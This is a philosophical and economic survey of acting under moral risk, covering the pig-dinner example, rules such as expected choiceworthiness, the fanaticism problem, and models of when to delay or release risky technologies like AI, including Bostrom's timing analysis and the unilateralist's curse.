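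Some critics object to any fixed order of priority between safety and expected value, because they think a large enough gain in either should justify some loss of the other. Stewart knows of no precise and coherent rule that allows this.

The models also leave open what counts as a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable Precaution or Unjust Discrimination?*, consider bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men, which officials had defended as a precaution because HIV is more common in that group. They extend the model that puts catastrophe first to cover ethical catastrophes. An official who regards unjust discrimination as catastrophic can no longer treat the ban as the safe choice, because the ban may avoid an infection only by committing a serious wrong.

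## Moral risk in contemporary philosophy, 2000 to the present

Towards the end of the twentieth century, philosophers returned to the problem of moral uncertainty, often while writing about abortion. Factual evidence alone cannot resolve this kind of doubt. For example, an official who is unsure whether a ban on blood donation is unjust cannot settle the question with better figures on infection. Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) made moral uncertainty a general subject.

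Moral risk was a small subject for some time. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles in modern times that dealt with it at length. They mention Medina, Pascal and Liguori in a footnote but otherwise leave the Catholic debate aside. Even so, the rules in the new literature are close to some of the rules from that debate.

### Three rules for one dinner

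In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) describes a man named Douglas who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. Douglas has tried to work out whether pigs have a moral status that would make this wrong, and he still doesn't know. He has other food that he would enjoy and knows is permissible to eat, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste.

Suppose Douglas has two options, with values invented for illustration. Act A is to eat lentils, which is permissible on every moral view and worth 0. Act B is to kill and eat the pig. This is worth +5 if permissible, because he would enjoy the meal more, and −100 if wrong.

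Lockhart's rule, which Guerrero quotes, is to choose an action with "the maximum probability of being morally right". If "right" means permissible, eating the lentils is certain to be right. Under this rule, Douglas should eat them whether he is 30 per cent or only 3 per cent confident that killing the pig is wrong.

Another rule is to follow one's favourite theory, the moral theory one finds most credible, and ignore the rest. Edward Gracely defended this rule in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman did so in 2014. If Douglas is choosing between a theory that permits killing the pig and one that forbids it, his favourite is the permissive theory at both levels of confidence, so he may eat the pig.

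MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a third rule as the default, which is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average over all the theories, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. If *p* is Douglas's confidence that killing the pig is wrong, the expected choiceworthiness of act B is

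5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*.

This is −26.5 when *p* is 30 per cent and +1.85 when *p* is 3 per cent. The lentils are worth 0, so they are the better choice when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

| Rule | At 30% confidence that B is wrong | At 3% | Nearest scholastic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockhart's rule | A | A | Absolute tutiorism |
| Favourite theory | B allowed | B allowed | Probabiliorism |
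| Expected choiceworthiness | A | B | Compensationism |

Lockhart's rule matches absolute tutiorism here because any doubt about the pig is enough to rule it out. The two rules give different results when no option is certain to be permissible. Absolute tutiorism then forbids everything, as it did for the merchant with hungry children, while Lockhart's rule selects whichever option is least likely to be wrong. But Lockhart's rule ignores how wrong each option might be. If one option has a 2 per cent chance of being a trivial lie and another has a 1 per cent chance of being murder, the rule selects the second. Lockhart did not rely on this rule alone, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts him among the defenders of expected value.

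The favourite-theory rule resembles probabiliorism only when there are two theories. Suppose Douglas is 40 per cent confident in a theory that permits the killing and 30 per cent confident in each of two theories that forbid it for different reasons. The favourite-theory rule permits the killing, although Douglas is 60 per cent confident that it is wrong. A probabiliorist would forbid it. If Douglas divides his theories more finely, his favourite might have less than 1 per cent of his confidence and still determine what the rule permits. Gustafsson gave the rule up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory the person takes seriously.

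Compensationism is a much better match for expected choiceworthiness. With a benefit of 5 and a gravity of 105 (the distance from +5 to −100), the compensationists' condition, *B* ≥ *p* × *G*, gives the same threshold. But compensationists only permitted the less safe course, and none of the scholastic rules obliged anyone to take it. At 3 per cent, expected choiceworthiness favours the pig, so a strict maximiser would criticise Douglas for eating lentils.

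### The case for caution

Guerrero thinks that Douglas is to blame for killing the pig. He defends a principle he calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill". If someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it unless she believes that something of substantial moral importance compels her to.

The theologians held that a hunter must not shoot if the thing in the thicket might be a man. Guerrero extends this caution from doubts about what something is to doubts about whether it matters morally. In Guerrero's example, Douglas knows that the animal in front of him is a pig. A probabilist could let him kill it if a solidly probable opinion held that pigs have no rights, since his doubt would seem to be about the law rather than the facts.

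In one argument, Guerrero asks us to imagine visitors from space who cannot communicate with us in any rich way and are unsure whether we have moral status. We would want them not to kill us for food while they were unsure, and we would think they ought not to. It is then hard to exempt ourselves from the same standard when we are unsure whether pigs have moral status.

He also holds that Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out not to matter. He compares Douglas to people who demolish a building without knowing whether anyone is inside, whom we blame even if it was empty. The comparison seems imperfect, because they could have looked inside, while Douglas has already made a reasonable effort to find out. But we would still blame them if they had no way to look and blew the building up because they enjoy explosions, and Douglas's reason for killing the pig is not much better than theirs.

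The principle's weak point is the word "know". Someone who is 95 per cent sure that trees have no moral status doesn't strictly know it, so the principle seems to make her blameworthy for using paper. Guerrero considers replacing "doesn't know" with a confidence below, say, 80 per cent. Douglas would then do wrong if he were 70 per cent confident that the pig lacks the relevant status, but not if he were 97 per cent confident. This makes the principle similar to moderate tutiorism. Guerrero doubts that the change would help with someone who is seriously unsure whether bacteria and bricks have moral status. He is willing to blame her for destroying them casually, because she ignores moral reasons she thinks may be real. This is more plausible as a criticism of her character than as a reason for her to spare the bricks.

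In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) applies a more flexible form of caution to a more contested case. One argument against abortion is that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and abortion does this to a foetus. Someone might reject this argument because she thinks the foetus is not the same individual as the later child, but that depends on difficult questions about personal identity on which able philosophers disagree. Moller argues that she should admit a real chance of error, just as a man who bets his farm on a complicated forecast of share prices should admit that he may have miscalculated.

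Simon May, writing about political disputes, denies that such an admission has any practical effect. On his view, a person has no reason to change her position until someone gives her a reason to think it is actually wrong. Moller answers with the case of Frank, the dean of a medical school, who can carry out some research using plan A or plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee approve of plan B. Six also approve of plan A, but the other four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork.

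Frank seems to be doing something wrong even if the majority is right, so May's view is too strong. Moller also rejects the opposite extreme, that we must avoid every moral risk, because nobody has to ruin her life to avoid a remote chance of a trivial wrong. He considers how likely the wrong is, how serious it would be, what the person would have to give up to avoid it, whether she is responsible for being in the situation, and whether refraining would be risky too.

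He concludes that moral risk gives a woman some reason to avoid abortion, but that other reasons can outweigh this one and that the risk does not obviously justify criminalizing abortion. Frank's case supports the claim that there is some reason, but it cannot show how strong that reason is when the alternative is continuing an unwanted pregnancy, because Frank would lose almost nothing by choosing plan B.

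### Demandingness and optional acts

Taking moral risks seriously can require a great deal. In an example that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give, Alice has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She doesn't know whether she has a duty to donate. Suppose she is only 10 per cent confident that she does, and that the meal is worth −100 if she does and +5 if she doesn't, with donating worth 0. The expected choiceworthiness of the meal is

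0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5,

so she should donate. The same calculation applies to her next £20. She could end up living largely by a moral view that she is 90 per cent sure is false.

The demand has a limit. As Alice gets poorer, each further £20 is worth more to her, and she may stop when it is worth more than about 11 on the same scale. She would give up restaurants but not her rent. A defender might compare her to a homeowner who insures against an unlikely fire, but insurance is usually cheap, and Alice might have to pay again and again.

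Expected choiceworthiness also makes it hard to see how an act could be optional. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of someone who has the last ticket to a play and knows that another person would enjoy it slightly more. Giving the ticket away would be generous, but he needn't do it. If the rule counts both people's pleasure equally, he has to give the ticket away. If it counts his own pleasure double, he has to keep the ticket, so he still isn't free to choose.

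The problem affects the lentils too. For most of their book, MacAskill and colleagues call an option permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy. On that definition, a theory that assigns 5 to killing the pig and 0 to eating lentils makes eating lentils wrong. Lockhart's rule would then favour killing the pig at both levels of confidence, because eating lentils would no longer be certainly permissible. The result in the table depends on the ordinary assumption that people may sometimes choose the less choiceworthy of two acts.

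A defender can say that expected choiceworthiness ranks the options without making the best one a duty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the word "appropriate" for what a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer. On this view, Douglas may eat lentils at 3 per cent, but he also violates no duty merely by killing the pig at 30 per cent, when that is the lower-ranked option, worth −26.5. To forbid the killing at 30 per cent while allowing the lentils at 3 per cent, the defender needs a further rule about how far below the best option a person may go, and for what reasons.

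### When every option may be wrong

Lentils are a convenient alternative because no theory in the example condemns them. But in many moral disputes, each side thinks the other's choice is wrong. In Moller's example of a dying infant in terrible pain, ending the infant's life may be wrong, but so may letting the suffering continue.

Suppose a doctor is 40 per cent confident that ending the infant's life is wrong, with a gravity of 100, and 60 per cent confident that refusing to do so is wrong, with a gravity of 50. Under Lockhart's rule, she should end the infant's life because that is less likely to be wrong. Under MacAskill's rule, she should refuse, because refusing has an expected choiceworthiness of −30, compared with −40 for ending the infant's life. A tutiorist has no safe course to recommend, since either choice might be wrong. The doctor has to decide whether "safer" means less likely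 to be wrong or less gravely wrong on average.

Guerrero's principle allows for some conflicts of this kind. Someone who has to kill either a human infant or an organism whose moral status is unknown may kill the organism, because saving the infant is a compelling moral reason. The principle works here because the infant's status is certain. It is less useful to the doctor, who might do wrong either way.

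Moller accepts that arguments from moral risk work best when nearly all the risk is on one side, and he thinks this is rare in controversial cases. He regards the risks as roughly balanced for euthanasia, capital punishment and income redistribution. Eating meat is an exception, because many people think it is seriously wrong and hardly anyone thinks avoiding it is wrong. He thinks the risk in abortion is usually one-sided too, since few people believe that a woman has a duty to have one. But he concedes that there may be such a duty if the child's life would not be worth living, or if another child would cause others in the community to starve.

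### Comparing values across theories

The calculation for Douglas puts +5 and −100 on the same scale, although each figure comes from a different moral theory. If the wrong were worth −10 instead, a 30 per cent chance that killing the pig is wrong would give the killing an expected choiceworthiness of +0.5, and he should kill it. He therefore needs a reason to think −100 is the right figure. Gracely and the philosopher Brian Hedden think that such comparisons between theories are impossible.

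Douglas has a fairly good answer because his two views disagree only about whether a pig has significant moral status. They agree about the value of a tasty meal and about how wrong it is to kill a being with that status for the sake of one, so he can use these points to set the scale. This method works less well for someone who is unsure whether to push one person in front of a train to save five. Utilitarians, who want the best total outcome, think she must push, and Kantians think she must not. The badness of four extra deaths and the badness of using a person as a means have no obvious common unit.

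Some philosophers suggest that all moral theories must evaluate options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. But many theories don't seem to use such a scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, Kantian ethics does not imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. In Douglas's case, the gap of 5 on the permissive view and the gap of 100 on the strict view both become 1. Killing the pig is then better whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *p*, or when *p* is below 50 per cent. He should therefore kill it at both levels of confidence, as his favourite theory allows. The adjustment removes the difference in stakes that made 30 per cent seem too risky.

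The result also depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose Douglas could eat a spoiled dish that is worth −95 on both views. The gap between the best and worst options is now 100 on each view, so the advantage of the pig on the permissive view shrinks to 0.05. At 30 per cent, killing the pig has a score of

0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.265,

and Douglas should eat the lentils. A dish that he would never order has changed his choice between the other two. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid this by looking at how much a theory's values vary across all possible options, not just the available ones. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the method needs some way of weighting them that isn't arbitrary.

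When theories only rank options, some philosophers treat the theories as voters. In a simple vote weighted by confidence, the pig option would win at both levels of confidence, by 70 to 30 and by 97 to 3. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would choose a method based on the information the theories provide, with expected choiceworthiness as the default when the necessary comparisons are possible. That is reasonable, but it means the strongest case for moral caution applies only when people can compare the stakes. Someone who cannot compare them lacks the main reason for giving a minority view more influence than its share of confidence.

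### Tiny credences in enormous stakes

When comparisons are possible, a theory with very little support can determine the decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory. If Douglas has one chance in a million of committing a wrong worth −1,000,000,000, that possibility alone lowers the act's expected choiceworthiness by 1,000. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Compensationists had a similar difficulty with mortal sins, whose gravity might be infinite.

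*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the room on the right. There is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the room on the left. A utilitarian theory favours the left, where the expected number of people saved is two. A theory based on duty favours helping the person in visible danger.

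| | Utilitarian theory (99% confidence) | Duty-based theory (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory in which it has 1 per cent confidence. This looks undemocratic, as Szabo and his colleagues say, but the example is less damaging if we take the figures seriously. If leaving the person on the right really might be that bad, a 1 per cent chance of it is a strong reason to go right, just as a 1 per cent chance that a gun is loaded is a strong reason not to fire it at anyone. The objection is much stronger when the chance is one in a billion and someone has invented huge stakes to offset it.

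Szabo and his colleagues propose two alternatives to the ordinary average. One is to choose the option with the highest median, the middle value when we weight each theory by our confidence in it. They prove that this rule is never fanatical. But the median value of killing the pig is +5 whenever Douglas is less than 50 per cent confident that it is wrong, so under this rule he could ignore even a 49 per cent chance of an atrocity.

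The other is a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme values at each end. Suppose Douglas leaves out 5 per cent of his confidence at each end. If he has 3 per cent confidence in the strict view, that view is left out entirely and the pig is worth +5, however grave the wrong would be. If he has 30 per cent, 25 points of confidence remain at −100 and 65 at +5, which gives an average of about −24.2, so he should eat the lentils. Like moderate tutiorism, this rule ignores a slight case against acting but gives weight to a substantial one. However, the cut-off causes trouble if the stakes are large enough, because moving from 5 to 6 per cent confidence can then change the answer from eating the pig to doing almost anything to avoid it.

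Ignoring small probabilities is also risky over time, because independent risks add up, as they did for the man who acted on five unrelated opinions in a year. Repeated moral risks are often not independent. If Douglas is 0.5 per cent confident that killing pigs is wrong and he eats 500 of them, either all the killings are wrong or none is. The chance of wrongdoing stays at 0.5 per cent, but the possible wrong is 500 times as large, which he would miss if he considered each dinner separately.

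There is an argument for letting tiny probabilities decide. Suppose we can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would gain more from the gamble, so the gamble is better for everyone in prospect. But it gives up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. The argument works with any number of people. It shows that refusing on principle to be moved by tiny probabilities sometimes means choosing an option that is worse for everyone in prospect, though it doesn't show that Douglas should accept whatever figure a far-fetched theory gives.

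### Harman's and Weatherson's objection

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think the search for a rule for acting under moral uncertainty is a mistake. On their view, what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs about the facts and on which moral principles are true. Her confidence in different moral principles usually makes no difference.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he is 10 per cent confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Suppose breaking the promise would be worth −10 and the grave wrong −100. Teaching Sue then has an expected value of −10 and refusing −9, so Bob would maximize expected value by refusing. Harman says he should teach her, and that Sue could rightly resent him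 if he didn't.

Her main argument has two premises:

1. If moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view is blameless when she acts on it.
2. Someone who is certain of a false moral view is not always blameless when she acts on it.
3. Therefore moral uncertainty does not affect what a person ought to do.

To support the second premise, she describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. He is clearly to blame. Unlike Max, who knows that he is killing innocent people, a woman who poisons her husband is not to blame if she reasonably believed she was giving him medicine.

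The second premise is convincing, but a defender of moral caution can reject the first. If "appropriate" means what a conscientious person with Max's beliefs would prefer, killing may be appropriate for Max, and he may still be to blame because his beliefs are monstrous. The theologians could not make this reply as easily, because they tied the rules for doubt directly to guilt. Any of them who thought Max's ignorance invincible would have had to excuse him.

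Bob's case is harder to answer. One could reply that the speeches don't justify 10 per cent confidence, and that the rule should use the confidence a person *ought* to have. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord leave open whether it should. Harman could answer that ethics is hard and that people can reason carefully and still reach terrible conclusions. If Bob's evidence did support 10 per cent confidence, the rule would still require him to break his promise to Sue.

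Harman can also explain some cases that seem to require moral caution. She imagines Betsy, who can press a button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser whose moral judgement Betsy rightly trusts says there is a 10 per cent chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy should not press it, but only because the advice suggests that the button might kill or injure someone. Perhaps Frank should listen to his committee for a similar reason, since he has not examined plan A himself. This explanation doesn't apply to Douglas, who knows what he is killing. Harman can say that he should not have killed a pig if pigs matter. If they don't, her view gives no reason to criticise him, whereas Guerrero would still blame him for taking the risk.

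Guerrero's verdict seems better in this case. Douglas thought he might be doing something terrible and went ahead for a slightly nicer dinner, which shows a lack of concern whatever the moral status of pigs. Weatherson would object that caring about whether one's acts are right, as opposed to caring about people and animals, is a kind of fetish. But Douglas could hesitate because the pig's life might matter, without caring about rightness in the abstract.

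Abelard Podgorski has argued that ignoring people's moral beliefs can also lead us to advise them to do what they are certain is wrong. Suppose a woman is sure that one of two teachers is right about everything, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. One says that prawns feel pain and that only pleasure and suffering matter. The other says that prawns feel nothing but that God forbids eating them. She is therefore certain that she should not eat prawns. Now suppose that in fact only pleasure and suffering matter, and that eating prawns is worth −2 if they feel pain and +5 if they don't. If we ignore her moral beliefs but keep her even odds about pain, eating prawns has an expected value of +1.5, so we would have to tell her to eat them. Harman could accept this, as she does for Bob, but it is an uncomfortable result for a view about what people should do in light of what they believe.

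Weatherson's other objection is that the search for a rule never ends. If Douglas is unsure which moral theory is true, he may also be unsure whether to use Lockhart's rule, his favourite theory or expected choiceworthiness. He then needs a rule for choosing among those rules, and he may be unsure about that too. Andrew Sepielli replies that accounting for more of one's uncertainty can be an improvement even if one can never account for all of it. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rules eventually agree on the best option as a person moves up through the levels of rules for choosing rules. At 30 per cent, Douglas doesn't need either reply, because all three rules permit him to eat the lentils. At 3 per cent, Lockhart's rule still requires the lentils but expected choiceworthiness favours the pig, so he has to decide which rule to trust.

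## Whether waiting is the safer option: models of delay, 1974 to 2026

Douglas could tell that the lentils were the safer dinner, but it is harder to tell whether a company makes anyone safer by holding back a new technology. The earlier release-or-hold table treated holding as permanent, but a company can also hold for a year and then decide. Waiting helps only if the company learns something in that time, and people may die or a rival may act in the meantime.

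### Why an irreversible act needs a stronger case

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied choices like that of a landowner deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness. If he develops it he can never restore it, but if he preserves it he can still develop it later. He doesn't yet know what the preserved land is worth, though he will find out with time.

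Suppose that developing the land is worth 10, and that preserving it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18, an average of 9. An owner who had to make a final choice now should develop. Now suppose he can wait until he knows what the preserved land is worth, but the delay loses him 2. Half the time he will then develop and get 10, and half the time he will preserve and get 18, so waiting is worth 14 − 2 = 12, and he should leave the land alone for now. The chance to learn raises the value above which he should develop at once from 9 to 14.

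Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Economists call the extra value of keeping such a choice open *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it arises when the future is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is something to learn by waiting. The owner doesn't have to be pessimistic or dislike risk, since he only compares averages. People who reject maximin therefore still have a reason to be cautious about irreversible acts.

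The result depends on how the owner learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner could discover the land's value only by building on part of it, he would learn nothing by waiting.

### A test before release

Suppose the company can buy a test that costs 1 and reveals whether the new technology is harmless or dangerous. If it is harmless, the company releases it and ends up with 9. If it is dangerous, the company holds it back and ends up with −51.

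| | Harmless | Dangerous | Expected value at a 2% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −1,000 | −10.2 |
| Hold for good | 0 | −50 | −1.0 |
| Test, then decide | +9 | −51 | 7.8 |

If *p* is the probability of danger, testing first has an expected value of

9(1 − *p*) − 51*p* = 9 − 60*p*.

Releasing at once is worth 10 − 1,010*p*, which is more than testing is worth only when *p* is below 1/950, or about 0.105 per cent. Without the option of testing, the limit was about ten times higher, at 1.04 per cent. Testing is also better than holding the technology back permanently, unless the technology is more than 90 per cent likely to be dangerous.

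The company's experts put the danger between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Holding for good is no longer best on any estimate in that range, and releasing at once is best only at the very bottom of it. Testing is worth at least 6 throughout, so Levi's two-step rule favours it. Maximin still favours holding for good, because its worst outcome, −50, is slightly better than testing's, −51. Maximin rejects testing because of this small difference, even though testing could show whether the worst case is the real one.

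Real tests make mistakes. If this one passes a tenth of dangerous technologies, its value at a 2 per cent chance of danger falls by 0.02 × 0.1 × 950 = 1.9, to 5.9. If it also fails a tenth of harmless ones, the company loses about 1 more in missed benefits, which leaves 4.9, so the test is still well worth buying. After a pass, the chance of danger is about 0.2 per cent. That is low enough to justify release, though a second, perfect test would still be worth buying first if one exists. But if the first test misses more than about 41 per cent of dangerous technologies, the company would do better to withhold the technology permanently than to buy the test and release the technology if it passes.

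### Growth against extinction

Some economic models of AI do not include the option of waiting. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent they gain. As they get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption.

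How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. If risk aversion is 2, welfare approaches a ceiling however rich people get, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start in either case. Jones says he made up both figures for the yearly risk, so his model is more useful for showing how much the results depend on them than for deciding how long to use AI.

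In his second model, people take the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because welfare has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, since a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a chance of dying from AI. Someone who expects AI to make people rich should therefore be cautious, but someone who expects it to halve mortality might accept a risk of more than one in four.

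Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. At a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case from 7.1 to about 3 per cent if AI brings no medical progress. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer.

Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden's 'The AI Dilemma' (2024), which summarises and extends Jones's paper, allows for pauses. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in some cases that the original calculation had missed.

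### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include learning from the start. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries using it would then be unable to switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times what it produces. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40.

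On these figures, the industries where a disaster would do least damage should switch first. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower in the second case because, in this model, a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of what is at stake, so a few years' delay at the beginning matters less. If the damage in an industry would be smaller than what the technology produces there, a more powerful technology should instead be adopted faster, though still gradually.

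Firms would switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 100 in each. At a 15 per cent chance of harm, using it for one period has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they will know by the second whether to stop. The 85 per cent chance of gaining another 10 adds 8.5, so adopting at once is worth 3.5, ignoring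 discounting, while waiting is worth nothing because nobody learns whether the technology is harmful.

This calculation assumes that people can stop using the technology. If they can't, a harmful technology causes another net loss of 90 in the second period, and adopting at once is worth −10. Gans shows that limited use can still be worthwhile as a way of learning. At an 11 per cent chance of harm, irreversible adoption by everyone would be worth −2, but adoption across half the economy would be worth about +1.

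The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can discover a harm before they use the technology widely. A laboratory test might show whether an AI model can help someone make a poison. It is less likely to show whether the model harms children's learning, Acemoglu and Lensman's example of a harm that might be irreversible. A trial in a few schools could help, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that such experiments would be a useful addition to their model. Gans's argument is much weaker for a disaster that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

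In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) argues that making developers pay for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, because they then have to consider the risk. But liability is a weak deterrent when the harm could cost more than the developer owns.

### When waiting costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks delay is far more harmful than these arguments for caution imply. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most such deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. Connell made a similar exception for the customer who would die without the possibly poisoned medicine. Unlike that customer, who could refuse the medicine, most people would have no say in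 whether superintelligence is launched.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

1,400(1 − *x*) > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

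This is an average, in which a 3 per cent chance of an enormously long life makes up for a 97 per cent chance of dying at once. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In later models he therefore gives less weight to additional years, but in the simple model this adjustment would lower the limit only to about 93 per cent.

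He also allows for research that makes a launch safer over time. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of waiting. If a year's research lowers the risk of disaster to 15 per cent, a person's chance of surviving through a successful launch rises from 80 per cent to 0.975 × 0.85, or about 83 per cent, so waiting is better. If the research lowers the risk only to 19 per cent, the chance of survival falls to about 79 per cent, and an immediate launch is better.

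Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk very little, and very fast progress favours a fairly early one because the risk soon becomes low. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so in many of his cases it is best to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it.

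Bostrom also models imperfect tests. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster fails a given test 20 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance fails it 10 per cent of the time. Such tests barely distinguish the two, but they usually expose a system that is 95 per cent likely to cause disaster. The people in charge should decide in advance how to respond to the results, instead of fixing a launch date. The tests are useful only if those people would delay after a failure.

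Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports acceleration, which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, another critic worried that people would cite its calculations in favour of acceleration, even though the calculations assume away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper explores one moral view without claiming that the view is correct.

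That moral view strongly affects the result, because Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If everyone who might live later also counts, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could then be justified if they reduced the risk. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. As Sunstein argued, there are risks on every side, and which option is safer depends partly on whose risks we count.

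### The unilateralist's curse

These models are mostly about when society as a whole should go ahead. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of launch timing, suggests that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. But several developers may be able to decide separately, and such a group can be dangerous even if none of them is selfish.

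Suppose five developers can each release the same dangerous technology, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67 per cent. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If the technology were safe and each developer had the same independent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that nobody released it would be only about 0.03 per cent.

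A developer who disagrees with all the others should therefore doubt its own judgement. Suppose the initial chance of danger is 2 per cent, and each developer's judgement is 80 per cent reliable whether the technology is safe or dangerous. If four developers judge it dangerous and one judges it safe, the chance of danger rises to about 57 per cent. The fifth developer should wait, even though its own tests looked good.

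The judgements must be independent, as with the five or six theologians. If all five developers relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same mistake, and the chance of a release would be 20 per cent instead of 67.

If the developers agreed to release only when at least three of the five judged the technology safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 6 per cent. But competitors may not tell one another what they have found, and a developer that loses the vote can still break the agreement.

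### Careless rivals

Since one release is enough, a cautious developer might decide that its restraint is pointless, or even harmful if a more careless developer goes first. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift work to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a version of this argument to its safety policy in 2026.

At a 2 per cent chance of danger, the company should hold even if a rival might then release the same technology with the same results. A release is worth −10.2 whoever makes it, while no release is worth −1. Holding is therefore better unless the rival is certain to release, because it leaves some chance that nobody will.

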